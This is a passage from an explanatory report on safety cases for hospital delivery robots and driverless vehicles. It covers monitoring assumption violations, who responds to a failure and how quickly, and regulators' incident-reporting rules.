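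Monitoring can reveal problems before anyone gets hurt. Suppose the hospital's 20 robots have 4,000 encounters a day, someone exceeds the assumed speed in one of every 1,000 encounters, and one in 10,000 of those cases leads to contact. The hospital would record four violations a day but only one contact in about seven years. By counting violations, it can learn within a week that its assumption about speed is wrong.

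Such warning signs are imperfect. The European Commission presented a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study of ordinary drivers. The best measure was the distance to the vehicle ahead, with a score of 0.883, which means that a randomly chosen crash would score as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Robots may also fail in ways that give no such warning. Consumer Reports says regulators need to know how far the vehicles have driven, because they can't calculate a crash rate from the number of crashes alone.

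Each side is right about some assumptions. If the estimated chance of getting into a lift is wrong, some deliveries arrive late, so the hospital can safely correct the estimate while the robot is in use. If people walk faster than expected, the robot can often detect this and stop in time. But if the scanner cannot detect a patient on the floor, the first sign may be an injury. A certifier should therefore require strong evidence about the scanner before deployment and not accept a promise to monitor it instead.

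### Who has to act when an assumption fails

Suppose a robot's monitor detects a child on a scooter in a corridor where the safety case assumes that nobody exceeds 1.5 m/s. Several people may need to respond, but none of them can react as quickly as the robot. A reasonable plan might look like this:

| Who acts | How soon | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | Within 0.2 s | Starts its fallback action and sends an alert |
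| Ward staff or a remote operator | Within minutes | Check that the corridor is safe before the robot continues |
| The hospital | The same day | Lowers the speed limit there for all its robots, or closes the corridor to them |
| The manufacturer | Within days | Checks whether other hospitals have the same problem, and reports it |
| The certifier or regulator | Within days or weeks | Confirms, narrows or suspends the approval |

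Engineers have to choose in advance how the robot will respond when a monitor detects a fault. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects weak brakes. Detecting the fault does not determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier in future, stop altogether or avoid more hazardous conditions.

The law mostly deals with the slower steps. According to Consumer Reports, the draft UN rules would require manufacturers to notify authorities promptly of critical events, follow up with short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and report periodically on wider trends. In the United States, a manufacturer has five working days to tell NHTSA about a safety defect, but the period starts only once the manufacturer determines that the defect exists.

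Regulators also depend on what the company tells them. Cruise gave NHTSA a false report about its crash in San Francisco, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles took 22 days after the crash to suspend the company's driverless permits. Under the UK Act, a company can commit an offence by withholding safety information or giving false safety information.

A violation in one robot may affect the whole fleet. A puddle in a corridor affects only the robots that use that corridor, but a software fault probably exists in every robot with the same version. Often nobody knows the cause at first, and the alert may arrive at night. The safety case should therefore name the person on duty who can stop the fleet, and state what happens if that person does not answer. For example, all the robots could stay out of corridors like the one where the violation occurred until someone has reviewed the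 alert.
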